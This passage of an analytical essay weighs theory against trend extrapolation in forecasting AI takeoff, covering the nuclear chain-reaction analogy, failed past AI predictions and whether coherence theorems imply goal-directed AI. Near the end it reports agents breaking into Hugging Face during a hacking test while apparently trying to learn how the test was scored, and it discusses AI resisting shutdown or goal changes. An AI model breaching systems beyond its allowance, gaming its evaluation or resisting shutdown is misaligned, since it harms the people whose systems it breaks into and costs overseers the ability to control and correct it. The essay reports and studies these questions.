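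The cost of explosive energy did not jump in this way. The next table gives AI Impacts' estimates of the cost, in 2014 dollars, of explosive energy equivalent to a ton of TNT.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
| --- | --- |
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early nuclear bombs, cost of one more bomb | $16,800 |
| Early nuclear bombs, including development | $111,000 |
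| Planned US nuclear weapons, 2013 | $400 |

The cost data are poor. The nuclear figures include the rest of the bomb, while the conventional figures cover only the explosive, which biases the comparison against nuclear weapons. The 2013 plan apparently included refurbished weapons. AI Impacts also had no long series of earlier prices, so it could not measure a discontinuity in cost. But only a very large error could hide a drop in cost as large as the jump in energy per weight. Nuclear explosives seem to have cost about as much as conventional ones at first, or more, and to have become much cheaper later.

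Christiano expects smooth progress on the measures people care about most, and AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* finds some support for this in the nuclear case. The price of explosive power did not jump, but the weight needed for a given amount of it fell suddenly, and armies cared somewhat less about weight than about price. However, the low weight allowed one aeroplane to destroy a city, so war could change suddenly even without a jump in price.

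Money might also explain part of the jump. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* notes that physicists mostly began to think nuclear weapons plausible around 1939, and that the United States then spent roughly 1 per cent of a year's output on them over a few years. It would be a strange coincidence if progress sped up just when the money arrived but the two were unrelated. The government may have spent so much because physicists could already foresee the jump. In that case, theory caused the spending, and no investor had an earlier chance to sell a weaker version.

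Grace sees no obvious counterpart in AI to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. Yudkowsky would point to the gap between chimpanzees and humans. But physicists could calculate the energy released by fission from known quantities, and nobody can make a comparable calculation for a new design of mind.

### What would correspond to *k*

Yudkowsky bases the analogy on the threshold for a self-sustaining chain reaction, not on the power of the bomb. In his discussion with Christiano, he suggested that the AI that ends the world might be "the first thing that went over neutron multiplication factor 1". His 2013 report uses the same threshold, with *k* standing for the return on cognitive reinvestment. Christiano called this model and two related ones "bonkers" and said he would love to bet on the question.

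Any such bet would need a way to measure the factor. The Chicago team knew *k* to within a few thousandths before they began to build. The returns to research, *r*, also have a threshold at 1, but Forethought's range for *r* was 0.4 to 3.6.

AI forecasters could try to copy Fermi's method. Human researchers would be the steady source, and AI would multiply their progress by 1 / (1 − *k*). Suppose AI made research 1.25 times as fast in one year, 1.67 times in the next and 2.5 times in the year after. The reciprocals, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, fall in a straight line. If the trend continued, they would reach zero two years later. On this model, research would already be twice as fast when *k* was 0.5. That supports Christiano's expectation of an earlier period in which AI is useful but cannot yet sustain its own progress.

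But the warning might come too late. The closer *k* is to 1, the more generations a pile of uranium needs to settle at its final output. At *k* = 0.99, it takes about 300 generations to reach 95 per cent of the hundredfold increase. Fermi's foils sat in the pile overnight, which was long enough. If a generation of AI improvements took a month, the same process would take 25 years. Meanwhile, the amplification of research would look far smaller than its final level, so forecasters would think the threshold was further away than it was.

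The size of each step also matters. The Chicago pile reached a *k* of 1.0006 about one layer beyond its critical size, so each layer near the end added roughly 0.0006. If each layer had added 0.02, a single layer could have taken the pile from safely below the threshold to far past the 0.65 per cent margin. Nobody knows how much a new generation of AI adds to AI's equivalent of *k*. If the steps are small, Christiano's gradual approach to the threshold is likely, but one large step can produce Yudkowsky's abrupt crossing even though the underlying formula is smooth.

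The analogy is weakest in treating *k* as fixed. In a pile, the uranium and graphite determine *k*, and the number of neutrons can grow thousands of times without changing it much. An AI that improves itself changes its own ability to make further improvements, and it also uses up the easiest ones. Suppose *k* starts at 1.10 and falls by 0.01 with each round. The size of the improvements peaks after ten rounds at 1.7 times the original and then shrinks. With *k* fixed at 1.10, the improvements would be 2.6 times the original size after ten rounds and still growing. An AI could therefore pass the threshold and soon fall back below it. Its *k* could also rise as it became better at research, which would make the explosion faster than a nuclear one with the same starting *k*.

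### What the physicists knew

Fermi could trust his extrapolation because neutrons in a small pile behave like neutrons in a large one. He knew what caused the reaction, and he could measure separately how many neutrons each fission released and how good each batch of graphite was. AI researchers can't be as sure that what they learn from small systems will hold for large ones. Gundlach's team found that results about training methods often may not carry over.

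Even good nuclear theory could mislead the people who used it. In 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. Its fuel contained two kinds of lithium. The designers knew that lithium-6 would produce fuel for fusion, but they expected lithium-7 to do nothing useful. The explosion was about three times as large as they had predicted because they had left out a single lithium-7 reaction. They made this mistake even though they understood the basic physics and had already tested a hydrogen device.

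Yudkowsky and Soares use both stories in *If Anyone Builds It*. They say that Fermi avoided disaster because he understood the pile, and that people are very far from understanding AI even a fraction as well. They imagine a sceptic who sees no reason to worry while scientists disagree about where the danger begins. They answer that not knowing where an explosion starts is a reason to stop adding material.

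This is a strong argument for caution, but the same ignorance makes it harder to forecast a sudden takeoff with confidence. Theorists of self-improving AI are closer to Szilard in 1933 than to Fermi in 1942. They can describe a process that would feed on itself, and Szilard's example is a good reason to take them seriously even when every trend is against it. But Szilard was wrong about beryllium, and he could not have known from his idea alone that uranium would work.

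AI companies could still copy one of the Chicago team's practices. Well before the critical layer, the builders put strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, into the pile and removed them once a day to measure how close the pile was to criticality. A company could limit how much of its research AI does, raise the limit in small steps, and measure the effect on progress before each increase.

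## Theory-driven predictions that failed in AI research

Szilard failed with beryllium, but his theory held up because another element did what he needed. AI researchers have also made predictions from theories of how thinking or learning works. Many of these predictions failed, either because the theory was wrong or because it was a correct theorem that didn't support the prediction people drew from it.

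### Symbols and search

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote some of the first programs that solved problems by reasoning. Their 1956 program, Logic Theorist, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work on the foundations of mathematics. They thought that a mind works by manipulating symbols, using rules of thumb, or heuristics, to avoid searching through every possibility, and that a computer could do the same.

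Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, predicted that within ten years computers would win the world chess championship, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs by then. Simon had presented these forecasts at a banquet for operations researchers in November 1957. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes Simon and Newell's broader claim that machines would handle the whole range of human problems in a "visible future".

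A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, in 1996, and a computer first beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997. Both achievements took about 40 years instead of the ten that Simon and Newell had predicted. Their ten-year figure did not come from the theory that thinking is symbol manipulation, which implies no date because it does not determine how much knowledge or computing power a skill requires. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a player who had read about their chess program and laughed at the forecast because he "knew too much about chess".

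Their methods also failed to spread from puzzles to everyday problems. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (1997), Newell worked increasingly on the inflexibility that kept the early programs from becoming a general theory of the mind. Newell and Simon still maintained in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, that a system of symbols has everything it needs for general intelligence. That claim is hard to refute, since any program that fails may only lack the right rules. But the premise that people could write the rules down failed. They managed it for logic, but not for recognising a face or following a conversation, which computers later learned to do from data.

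### What Minsky and Papert proved

A perceptron, an early kind of neural network, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should switch on when exactly one of them is 1. With weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and threshold θ, this requires

0 ≤ θ, *w*₁ > θ, *w*₂ > θ, and *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ θ.

The second and third conditions make the sum of the weights greater than 2θ. Since θ is not negative, the sum is also greater than θ, which contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works.

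Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved much more general results of this kind in *Perceptrons* (1969). For example, they considered perceptrons whose inputs come from detectors that are each connected to some of an image's pixels. Such a perceptron can determine whether an image has an odd number of black pixels only if at least one detector is connected to every pixel.

These theorems are still true, but they apply to machines with a single layer of adjustable weights. A machine with one more layer can easily solve the two-input problem. One unit switches on when at least one input is on, another switches on when both are, and the output unit switches on when the first unit is on and the second is off. Researchers knew this in 1969 but had no good way to train such networks. Minsky and Papert expected extending the machines to many layers to be "sterile", though they called this an intuitive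 judgement and thought somebody should investigate it.

Many people nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end. They wrongly assumed that the limits of one layer would carry over to many, which the book had not proved. Most AI researchers worked on symbolic methods for the next decade. Minsky and Papert later replied that research on perceptrons had already stalled for lack of theory, so the book may not have been the only cause. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight in a layered network contributes to its errors.

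### Chess without general intelligence

Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. Douglas Hofstadter made a more definite guess in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might say that it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

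The theory that a program would need general intelligence to play top-level chess was a reasonable inference from how people play. Human masters consider only a few continuations and choose among them using judgement that seems to draw on the whole mind. IBM's Deep Blue instead examined about 200 million positions a second, and it could do nothing except play chess. The theory failed because it assumed a machine would need the abilities people use for the same task. Extending the steady rise in chess programs' ratings, without asking what chess requires, would have produced a better forecast.

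Forecasters who mistakenly believed that champion-level chess required general intelligence had a reason, before 1997, to expect that a computer champion was far away. After a computer beat the world champion that year, the same belief would have been a reason to think that general intelligence had arrived.

### More parameters than data

Statisticians had a good reason to distrust very large neural networks. A model with enough adjustable numbers can fit any data, including random noise, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will do well on new cases. A typical guarantee in learning theory limits the gap between a model's error on new data and its error on its training data to roughly

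√(*d*/*n*),

where *d* measures the model's capacity to fit arbitrary data and *n* is the number of examples. For a neural network, *d* is usually at least about as large as the number of parameters.

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues reported experiments on a network with about 1.6 million parameters, trained on 50,000 labelled photographs. The formula gives an upper limit on the error rate of √32, or about 5.7, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. But the network classified about 86 per cent of new photographs correctly, even without the usual techniques for preventing overfitting. When the researchers replaced the labels with random ones, the same kind of network memorised those too, and did no better than chance on new photographs. It could therefore have memorised the real labels, but it learned something from them that applied to new photographs.

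The guarantee was only an upper limit, so it never implied that large networks would fail. Gradient descent often finds fairly simple patterns even when a network has many parameters, for reasons researchers only partly understand. People who expected failure had assumed that the number of parameters determines how complicated a pattern training finds. Peter Bartlett had already proved in the 1990s that the size of a network's weights can matter more than their number.

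Mikhail Belkin and colleagues later showed that the old expectation is right for some model sizes. As a model grows, its error on new data can rise until the model is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, and then fall again. Someone who knew no theory and extrapolated from the rising part of this curve would have wrongly predicted, as the statisticians did, that the error would keep rising.

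### What machines could never learn

Sceptics of AI have relied on theory too. Noam Chomsky argued in 1957 that no statistical model could distinguish "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" from the same words in reverse order. Neither sentence had occurred in English, he thought, so a model would treat both as equally improbable. In 2000 Fernando Pereira tested a simple model that groups similar words and estimates how likely one group is to follow another. Fitted to newspaper text, it made the grammatical version about 200,000 times more probable. This does not refute Chomsky's better-known claim about children, who learn to speak from far less language than modern AI systems are trained on.

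Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system which learns only from text cannot learn what words mean, because the text doesn't include the things the words refer to. In an appendix, they asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they argued that any pure language model would. The same year, OpenAI's tests found that GPT-3 solved nearly all two-digit additions and about 80 per cent of three-digit ones after seeing some examples. Bender and Koller can still deny that GPT-3 knows what a number is, but their prediction about its behaviour failed because text contains enough regularity for a model to learn some arithmetic.

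Some arguments that AI is impossible depend on a hidden assumption. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examine one that the philosopher John Lucas based on Gödel's theorem. The theorem implies that any consistent formal system containing arithmetic has a true statement it cannot prove. Lucas thought people could see that such statements are true, so no machine could equal a human mind. Armstrong and Sotala point out that Lucas assumes a real program would be more like an ideal logician than like a person. People manage despite being inconsistent, and nobody has written down the equivalent unprovable statement for a human being.

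They found a similar gap in an argument by Bruce Edmonds, who used mathematical results to show that no intelligence can do better than average in every possible environment. His conclusion still allows a machine to outperform every human in every situation a human will ever meet.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had a better record than most. In 1965 he predicted that AI researchers' optimism would fade, and he correctly identified ambiguity in language as a major obstacle. But he also concluded that nobody could do anything directly towards building intelligent digital machines. He had judged the methods of his time correctly, but he wrongly assumed that digital computers could use no others.

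### The 2008 debate in hindsight

Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate with Hanson is the most relevant case for forecasts of takeoff. By 2021, neural networks had become much more capable without rewriting their own code, mainly because researchers had trained larger ones on more data. In a discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo argued that Yudkowsky's expectations had gone wrong because he had relied on the abstraction of recursive self-improvement.

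Yudkowsky gave a different diagnosis, using what he calls the Law of Earlier Failure. People usually fail at one of many boring points before they reach the interesting part of a problem, where they imagined failing. A company may worry about how its app will handle a million users and then collapse because it can't hire enough programmers to build the app. In 2008 Yudkowsky looked for the strongest argument against Hanson's reasons for expecting slow progress, and chose recursive self-improvement. He overlooked the duller possibility that Hanson's reasons would fail sooner, because developers could make progress on a problem by using 10,000 of Google's AI chips.

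He partly blamed the audience, so many of whom took Hanson's arguments seriously that he concentrated on answering them and neglected the ways reality might differ from his own view in either direction. He said that if somebody had argued for even faster progress, he might have considered scaling and had a chance to be explicitly wrong about it.

Yudkowsky described his argument about recursive self-improvement as a right argument about the wrong subject, as opposed to a wrong argument about the right subject. He said he had always claimed that a sufficiently advanced AI would get much further through recursive self-improvement, and had never claimed that AI would reach human-level generality that way. On this account, the deep learning revolution did not test his argument.

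Ngo first called the distinction mostly semantic. His stronger objection was that a forecast based on an abstraction also assumes that nothing else will make the abstraction irrelevant. If that assumption is false, the argument is wrong as a forecast, even if the abstraction is sound. Yudkowsky agreed, and said he had learned to state such assumptions openly. Ngo then argued that if someone had told them in 2008 that a surprising revolution in AI was coming, they should have become less confident in recursive self-improvement as a guide to AGI, even without knowing what the revolution was. He said the possibility of another revolution should likewise reduce Yudkowsky's confidence in his claims about consequentialism.

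Yudkowsky thought another surprise was quite possible, but he objected to counting on one that would help in a particular place. That is a fair answer to someone whose plan depends on a helpful surprise, but it is less convincing against Ngo, who needed only the weaker claim that an unknown surprise makes every detailed model less reliable.

Yudkowsky's account also leaves out part of what he said in 2008. He described a small team in a basement finding some deep insights and producing an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. This prediction of how developers would reach advanced AI now looks wrong about both the size of the projects and the computing power they need. Hanson put more weight on computing power and on the amount of knowledge a system contains, which fits later progress better. But he also praised Cyc, a project to enter common-sense facts into a computer by hand, and Cyc had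 little to do with later progress.

### How Yudkowsky read GPT-3

In another of the 2021 conversations (Ngo and Yudkowsky), Ngo asked whether GPT-3 was evidence for Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky called it some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, who had helped lead the work on GPT-3 and had made something like an advance prediction. Yudkowsky considered Amodei's view close to Christiano's. But he did not believe that developers could reach human-level performance by simply scaling the same design to 3 × 10^14 parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3. He couldn't recall predicting, between 2008 and 2015, which abilities AI would gain before AGI.

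Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 combined shallow thinking with an enormous amount of reading. He said someone at the 10th percentile of human intelligence would know less but could learn to do better in a narrow area. Ngo proposed giving such people an economics textbook for a month and then comparing their answers with GPT-3's. Yudkowsky objected that the comparison would be unfair because GPT-3 had not learned from textbooks. Ngo then imagined a later model that could debate competently with an economics professor. Yudkowsky said this would not show any ability to do science if the model had read the arguments somewhere. His view also allowed for AI systems writing papers that reviewers praised, because he distrusted the reviewers.

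Each of these replies is defensible, but together they left few observations that could count against Yudkowsky before AI made real scientific discoveries. Ngo said the position was not unreasonable but made it harder to find tests on which they disagreed. Yudkowsky did offer one fairly definite expectation. He suspected that training by gradient descent, without much general intelligence, would reach its limits below the level of even an unintelligent human. Ngo called that a strong prediction.

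### Garfinkel's list and the objections to it

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that Yudkowsky's record should make people cautious about adopting his probabilities. He gave two examples that he considered clear failures. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

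The nanotechnology forecast allows a direct comparison of theory and trend extrapolation. Yudkowsky had seen a graph of the smallest objects people could manipulate, and he remembered it reaching the scale of atoms in about 2035. He dismissed the graph because it predated instruments that could already move single atoms. According to Yudkowsky, K. Eric Drexler, the best-known theorist of nanotechnology, was then suggesting a date of about 2013. Yudkowsky's and Drexler's dates have both passed without the technology, so the trend line has done better so far.

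Garfinkel's other examples are more disputable. He criticises Yudkowsky for being confident in 2008 that progress would be sudden and local and would need little computing power. He notes that the debate included the possibility of economic output growing by twenty orders of magnitude in about a week, but Yudkowsky had said that this "doesn't sound right" except for the final stage, after an AI had nanotechnology. Garfinkel still considers the forecast extreme and the arguments for it weak. He also thinks that Yudkowsky treated early arguments for AI risk as almost decisive, gave too much weight to coherence arguments, and never publicly took these mistakes into account.

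Garfinkel called the examples cherry-picked and said a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky. He also gave himself about a 50 per cent chance of later wanting to correct something. The list shows that Yudkowsky has been very confident about technologies that did not arrive, but it can't be used to estimate how often he is wrong.

Ngo objected in the comments that a mixed record comes with working on new questions. He argued that people with clean records have mostly avoided making large claims, and that Yudkowsky identified the problem of AI risk before almost anyone else. Ngo accepted that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but wanted readers to correct for this and still take his overall view seriously. Garfinkel replied that someone can be an unusually original thinker without assigning unusually reliable probabilities.

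Rohin Shah gave an example of why the probabilities matter. If AI is 99.99 per cent likely to kill everyone, preventing a catastrophic pandemic will matter in only one future out of 10,000, but if the risk is below 50 per cent, prevention will matter in more than half of them. Garfinkel and Shah have the better case on forecasting, because the originality of Yudkowsky's theory is a good reason to study it but isn't evidence about when or how suddenly AGI will arrive.

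### Ninety-five predicted dates

A larger sample is a better test of theory than one person's record. Armstrong and Sotala used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 included a timeline, and Armstrong reduced each one to a single date for human-level AI. Gaps of fifty years between these dates were common.

Armstrong and Sotala classified 62 of the predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. Of the expert predictions, 21 (34 per cent) put AI between 16 and 25 years in the future, as did 13 (39 per cent) of the non-expert ones. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They also tested the suspicion that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, and rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

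Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so an expert who gave an argument counted as a non-expert, and some people, including Kurzweil, Moravec and Good, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the data.

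| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years away | More than 75 years away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

These groups differ a great deal, so the data no longer support the claim that experts and non-experts make similar predictions. The preference for dates 10 to 25 years away still appears in every group except "others", though the numbers are small. This preference doesn't prove bias, since people who think AI is about 20 years away may be more likely to publish a prediction.

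### Whether theory has the worse record

The data on past predictions don't show that theory failed more often than extrapolation. Armstrong and Sotala's collection recorded how each forecaster reasoned, but 15 failed predictions are too few to compare several methods, and the same person often gave different reasons on different occasions. Many forecasters also combined theory and extrapolation to arrive at a date. Moravec, for example, used Moore's law to predict when computers would match the brain, then assumed that AI would follow.

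People also remember some failures much better than others. In the early 1970s, Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists, and most did not expect human-level AI by 2014. They were right, but few people cite them, and Armstrong and Sotala's collection counts the whole survey as a single prediction. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that publicly volunteered dates are too early by less than a decade, because early dates attract more attention, and that dates from groups optimists are especially likely to join are too early by about two decades.

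Predictions based on extrapolation have also failed. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil extended trends in computing to make predictions for 2009. Nine volunteers later judged 42 per cent of them true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. The trends mostly held, but Kurzweil often misjudged what people would do with the faster computers. The organisers of a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, whose 1955 proposal gave AI its name, relied on something like a reference class. They had solved many hard problems by starting with simple models, so they expected ten people to make significant progress on language or abstraction in two months.

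Trend models can also contain unstated theories. Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing a model by asking whether it would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law does fairly well on this test because it seems to need little more than a market economy and no major catastrophe. Hanson's model of growth modes does worse because it treats the date of the Industrial Revolution as more or less inevitable, which many historians would dispute.

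In several of the failures above, the theorist concluded that a machine could not do something, or could not do it without some other ability, because he knew of no way it could. Hofstadter knew of no route to championship chess that avoided general intelligence, and Chomsky knew of no statistics that could handle a new sentence. The theories that held up made claims about a precisely described class of machines. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that a single machine could carry out any computation given the right instructions, and every ordinary computer now relies on this. Minsky and Papert's theorem also holds for every perceptron it describes.

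How quickly researchers could check a theory also mattered. Zhang's team could test the statisticians' expectation with an ordinary experiment, and theorists began revising their account of large networks within a few years. AGI forecasters get almost no feedback, and Armstrong and Sotala cite research showing that experts judge badly when feedback is slow or missing.

Yudkowsky values deep theories mainly for what they rule out, but theories of AI have most often failed when they ruled something out. His claim that AI will have little economic effect before it gains a core of general reasoning assumes that nobody will find a way to do most valuable work without that core. Hofstadter likewise assumed that nobody would find a way to play chess at the highest level without general reasoning. Yudkowsky's claim that a sufficiently capable AI could improve itself quickly doesn't need such an assumption,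 because it allows for more than one way to build that AI.

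## Whether coherence arguments have the standing of physical laws

Minsky and Papert's theorem held for the machines it described, but people wrongly applied it to others. Yudkowsky bases much of what he expects from advanced AI on the mathematical theory of rational choice, which he counts as deep knowledge. If this theory applies to AI as firmly as physics applies to engines, forecasters can use it to predict how a capable system will behave before any trend shows it. Whether it does depends on what mathematicians have proved and which agents their proofs cover.

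### The theorem and the money pump

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about agents that choose between lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. The philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out its four axioms in *There are no coherence theorems*. In slightly simplified form they are:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
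- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still does when someone mixes each with the same chance of a third lottery.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse.

An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if one can give each outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

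Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas and bananas to cherries. Let an apple have a utility of 1 and a cherry a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between a banana and a lottery that gives a 70 per cent chance of an apple and otherwise a cherry, the banana has a utility of 0.7. The agent will then refuse to trade the banana for the same lottery with a 60 per cent chance of an apple. It does not need to calculate these utilities, because they only describe its choices.

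The conclusion about losing money comes from the money pump, an argument separate from the theorem. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 unit to exchange anything for something it prefers. If it starts with A and is offered C, then B, then A, it pays for each trade and ends up with A again, 3 units poorer.

| Trade | What it holds afterwards | Total paid |
| --- | --- | --- |
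| A for C | C | 1 |
| C for B | B | 2 |
| B for A | A | 3 |

The agent is back where it began and 3 units poorer. Its strategy is dominated, meaning another available strategy was better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

Beliefs can also cause a sure loss. Someone who thinks rain and no rain tomorrow are each 60 per cent likely would pay 0.60 each for two tickets, one worth 1 if it rains and the other worth 1 if it doesn't. They would pay 1.20 in total and collect 1 whatever the weather.

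Even the simple pump can fail if the agent knows all three offers in advance, because it can stop at C, which it prefers to the A it would otherwise end up with. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives money-pump arguments for each of the four axioms. These arguments all need assumptions about how the agent plans, which is why Thornley insists that their conclusions are not theorems.

### From the theorem to a forecast

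Thornley reconstructs the usual coherence argument about AI in three steps:

1. An agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not follow dominated strategies.
3. Sufficiently advanced AI will therefore act as if it were maximizing expected utility.

Writers on AI risk typically add that such a system will pursue goals in the ordinary sense. They say it will probably seek power and resources, which help with almost any goal, and will resist people who try to shut it down or change its goals. Thornley traces the argument to a 2007 paper by Stephen Omohundro, who claimed to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's result from the absence of exploitable weaknesses.

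In his exchange with Ngo, Yudkowsky suggested homework for anyone who wanted to understand utility as he does. They should take an agent whose choices supposedly can't fit utility theory, find a way to pump money out of it or an offer of free money it would refuse, and repeat this a few dozen times. Ngo asked about an agent that refuses money out of honour. One of Yudkowsky's answers was that an observer may be able to see honour as a way of steering towards some outcome, even if the agent doesn't see it that way. This is a reasonable claim about people, but it makes it harder to find behaviour that would count against the theory.

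### Whether any behaviour fits

Rohin Shah had made a similar complaint in 2018, when he argued that any behaviour at all maximizes some utility function. Let *h* be the complete history of what an agent does and what happens to it, and define

*U*(*h*) = 1 for the history that the agent actually produces, and 0 for every other.

If a utility function can rank whole sequences of actions, a robot that twitches forever maximizes one that ranks endless twitching highest. The victim of a money pump also maximizes a utility function if it values the whole sequence of trades. Similarly, a tourist who flies from London to Paris, then to Rome and back to London pays for three flights and ends where she began, but she has not been exploited, because she wanted the trip. If every behaviour maximizes some utility function, a forecaster can't predict anything about what an AI will do just from knowing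 that it maximizes expected utility. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts Shah's conclusion that coherence does not logically require an agent to be goal-directed.

Most of the replies accept the logic but dispute how much it matters. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the argument technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between the axioms and the pursuit of goals. Another critic pointed out that observers often know what a system would do in many situations, not just what it did in one. Shah agreed that the theory then has some content, but held that coherence arguments do not imply danger from AI without further assumptions about the world or about which utility functions are likely. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defended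 the weaker claim that the arguments give a reason to expect pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, even if they do not guarantee it.

Training is a plausible source of such pressure. One commenter on Shah's essay argued that when developers reward an AI for its results, they penalize strategies that go round in circles, and so train away any preference for circular histories. The commenter cited as an example the July 2026 attack on the software company Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into during a test of their hacking ability. METR's investigation, published that August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. These agents were clearly pursuing something beyond the next action, although one incident can't show how stable their aims were.

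Another commenter replied that this argument supplies the premise Shah had found missing. Predicting dangerous behaviour requires showing that an AI will care about outcomes, and then that a competent AI which cares about outcomes is dangerous. The way companies train AI is good evidence for the first claim, but the theorem is not. Shah came to think that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, would probably produce strongly goal-directed AI, so he objects to the proof more than to the prediction.

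### Preferences with gaps

Thornley disputes the argument's first step. He reviews the results that writers on AI have called coherence theorems and finds that none shows that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not mention such strategies, and neither do the later versions by Leonard Savage and by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey. The arguments about betting on the weather constrain beliefs but not preferences. The complete class theorem from statistics does concern dominated strategies, but its proof assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

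Completeness is the axiom he doubts most. It rules out what he calls a preferential gap, which is easily confused with indifference. Someone indifferent between two identical pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gains a dollar. But a person who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when a dollar is added to the egg. No utility function fits this person's preferences, because if the egg and the album had equal utility, the extra dollar would make the person prefer the egg.

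Such a person may look easy to exploit. They could exchange the egg and a dollar for the album, since they don't prefer what they already have, and then exchange the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. Thornley answers that their preferences don't force them to make both trades. They can follow a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than something they have already turned down. After trading away the egg and the dollar, they would keep the album rather than accept the egg alone.

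Thornley shows that this policy protects an agent from every money pump for Completeness and never requires it to act against its preferences. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can work backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms all assume Completeness, so Thornley thinks they fail along with the argument for Completeness. The pump in the table still works against many agents with circular preferences, but an agent's preferences can be incomplete without being circular, and Thornley thinks Omohundro missed this distinction.

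One objection is that the policy gradually fills the gaps in the agent's preferences. After the first trade, the owner of the album acts like somebody who ranks it above the egg. A critic argued that agents with gaps will tend to commit themselves in ways that complete their preferences, and so end up maximizing utility. Thornley replied that the critic had considered only one decision rule, under which an agent turns down any trade that looks worse by at least one of its standards. Under Thornley's own policy, the agent's choice depends on what it has turned down before, so it can choose differently next time.

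Another critic urged Thornley to describe a concrete AI system that was intelligent, powerful and economically useful but had incomplete preferences. Thornley replied in the discussion of his post that he was working on it. People may already be an example. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, describe such preferences as ubiquitous in ordinary life, yet people have built all existing technology. This shows that incomplete preferences are compatible with great ability, though it doesn't show that AI training will leave preferences incomplete.

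Preferential gaps could matter a lot for safety. An AI with a gap between continuing to run and shutting down might not give up anything to prevent a shutdown, even if it pursued its other aims very competently. But an AI with gaps could still want more resources, just as a person with a gap between two items still prefers either item plus a dollar to that item alone. Thornley's objection defeats the proof that advanced AI must have a single utility function, but it gives little reason to expect such AI to be harmless.

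Shah's and Thornley's objections apply to different versions of the theory. If utility depends only on final outcomes, the theory rules out many kinds of behavior, but someone has to show that an AI's preferences are complete and concern outcomes. Yudkowsky's forecast needs this version. If utility can depend on entire histories, everything maximizes some utility function, including the egg owner, so the theory rules out no behavior.

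### What Ngo asked for

Ngo asked how far the theory's successes in economics supported it. Yudkowsky answered that the Apollo space programme was much deeper evidence, because evolution had trained "protein blobs" to run around the savanna and they had also gone to the moon. Ngo replied that he was asking whether the theory had made successful predictions.

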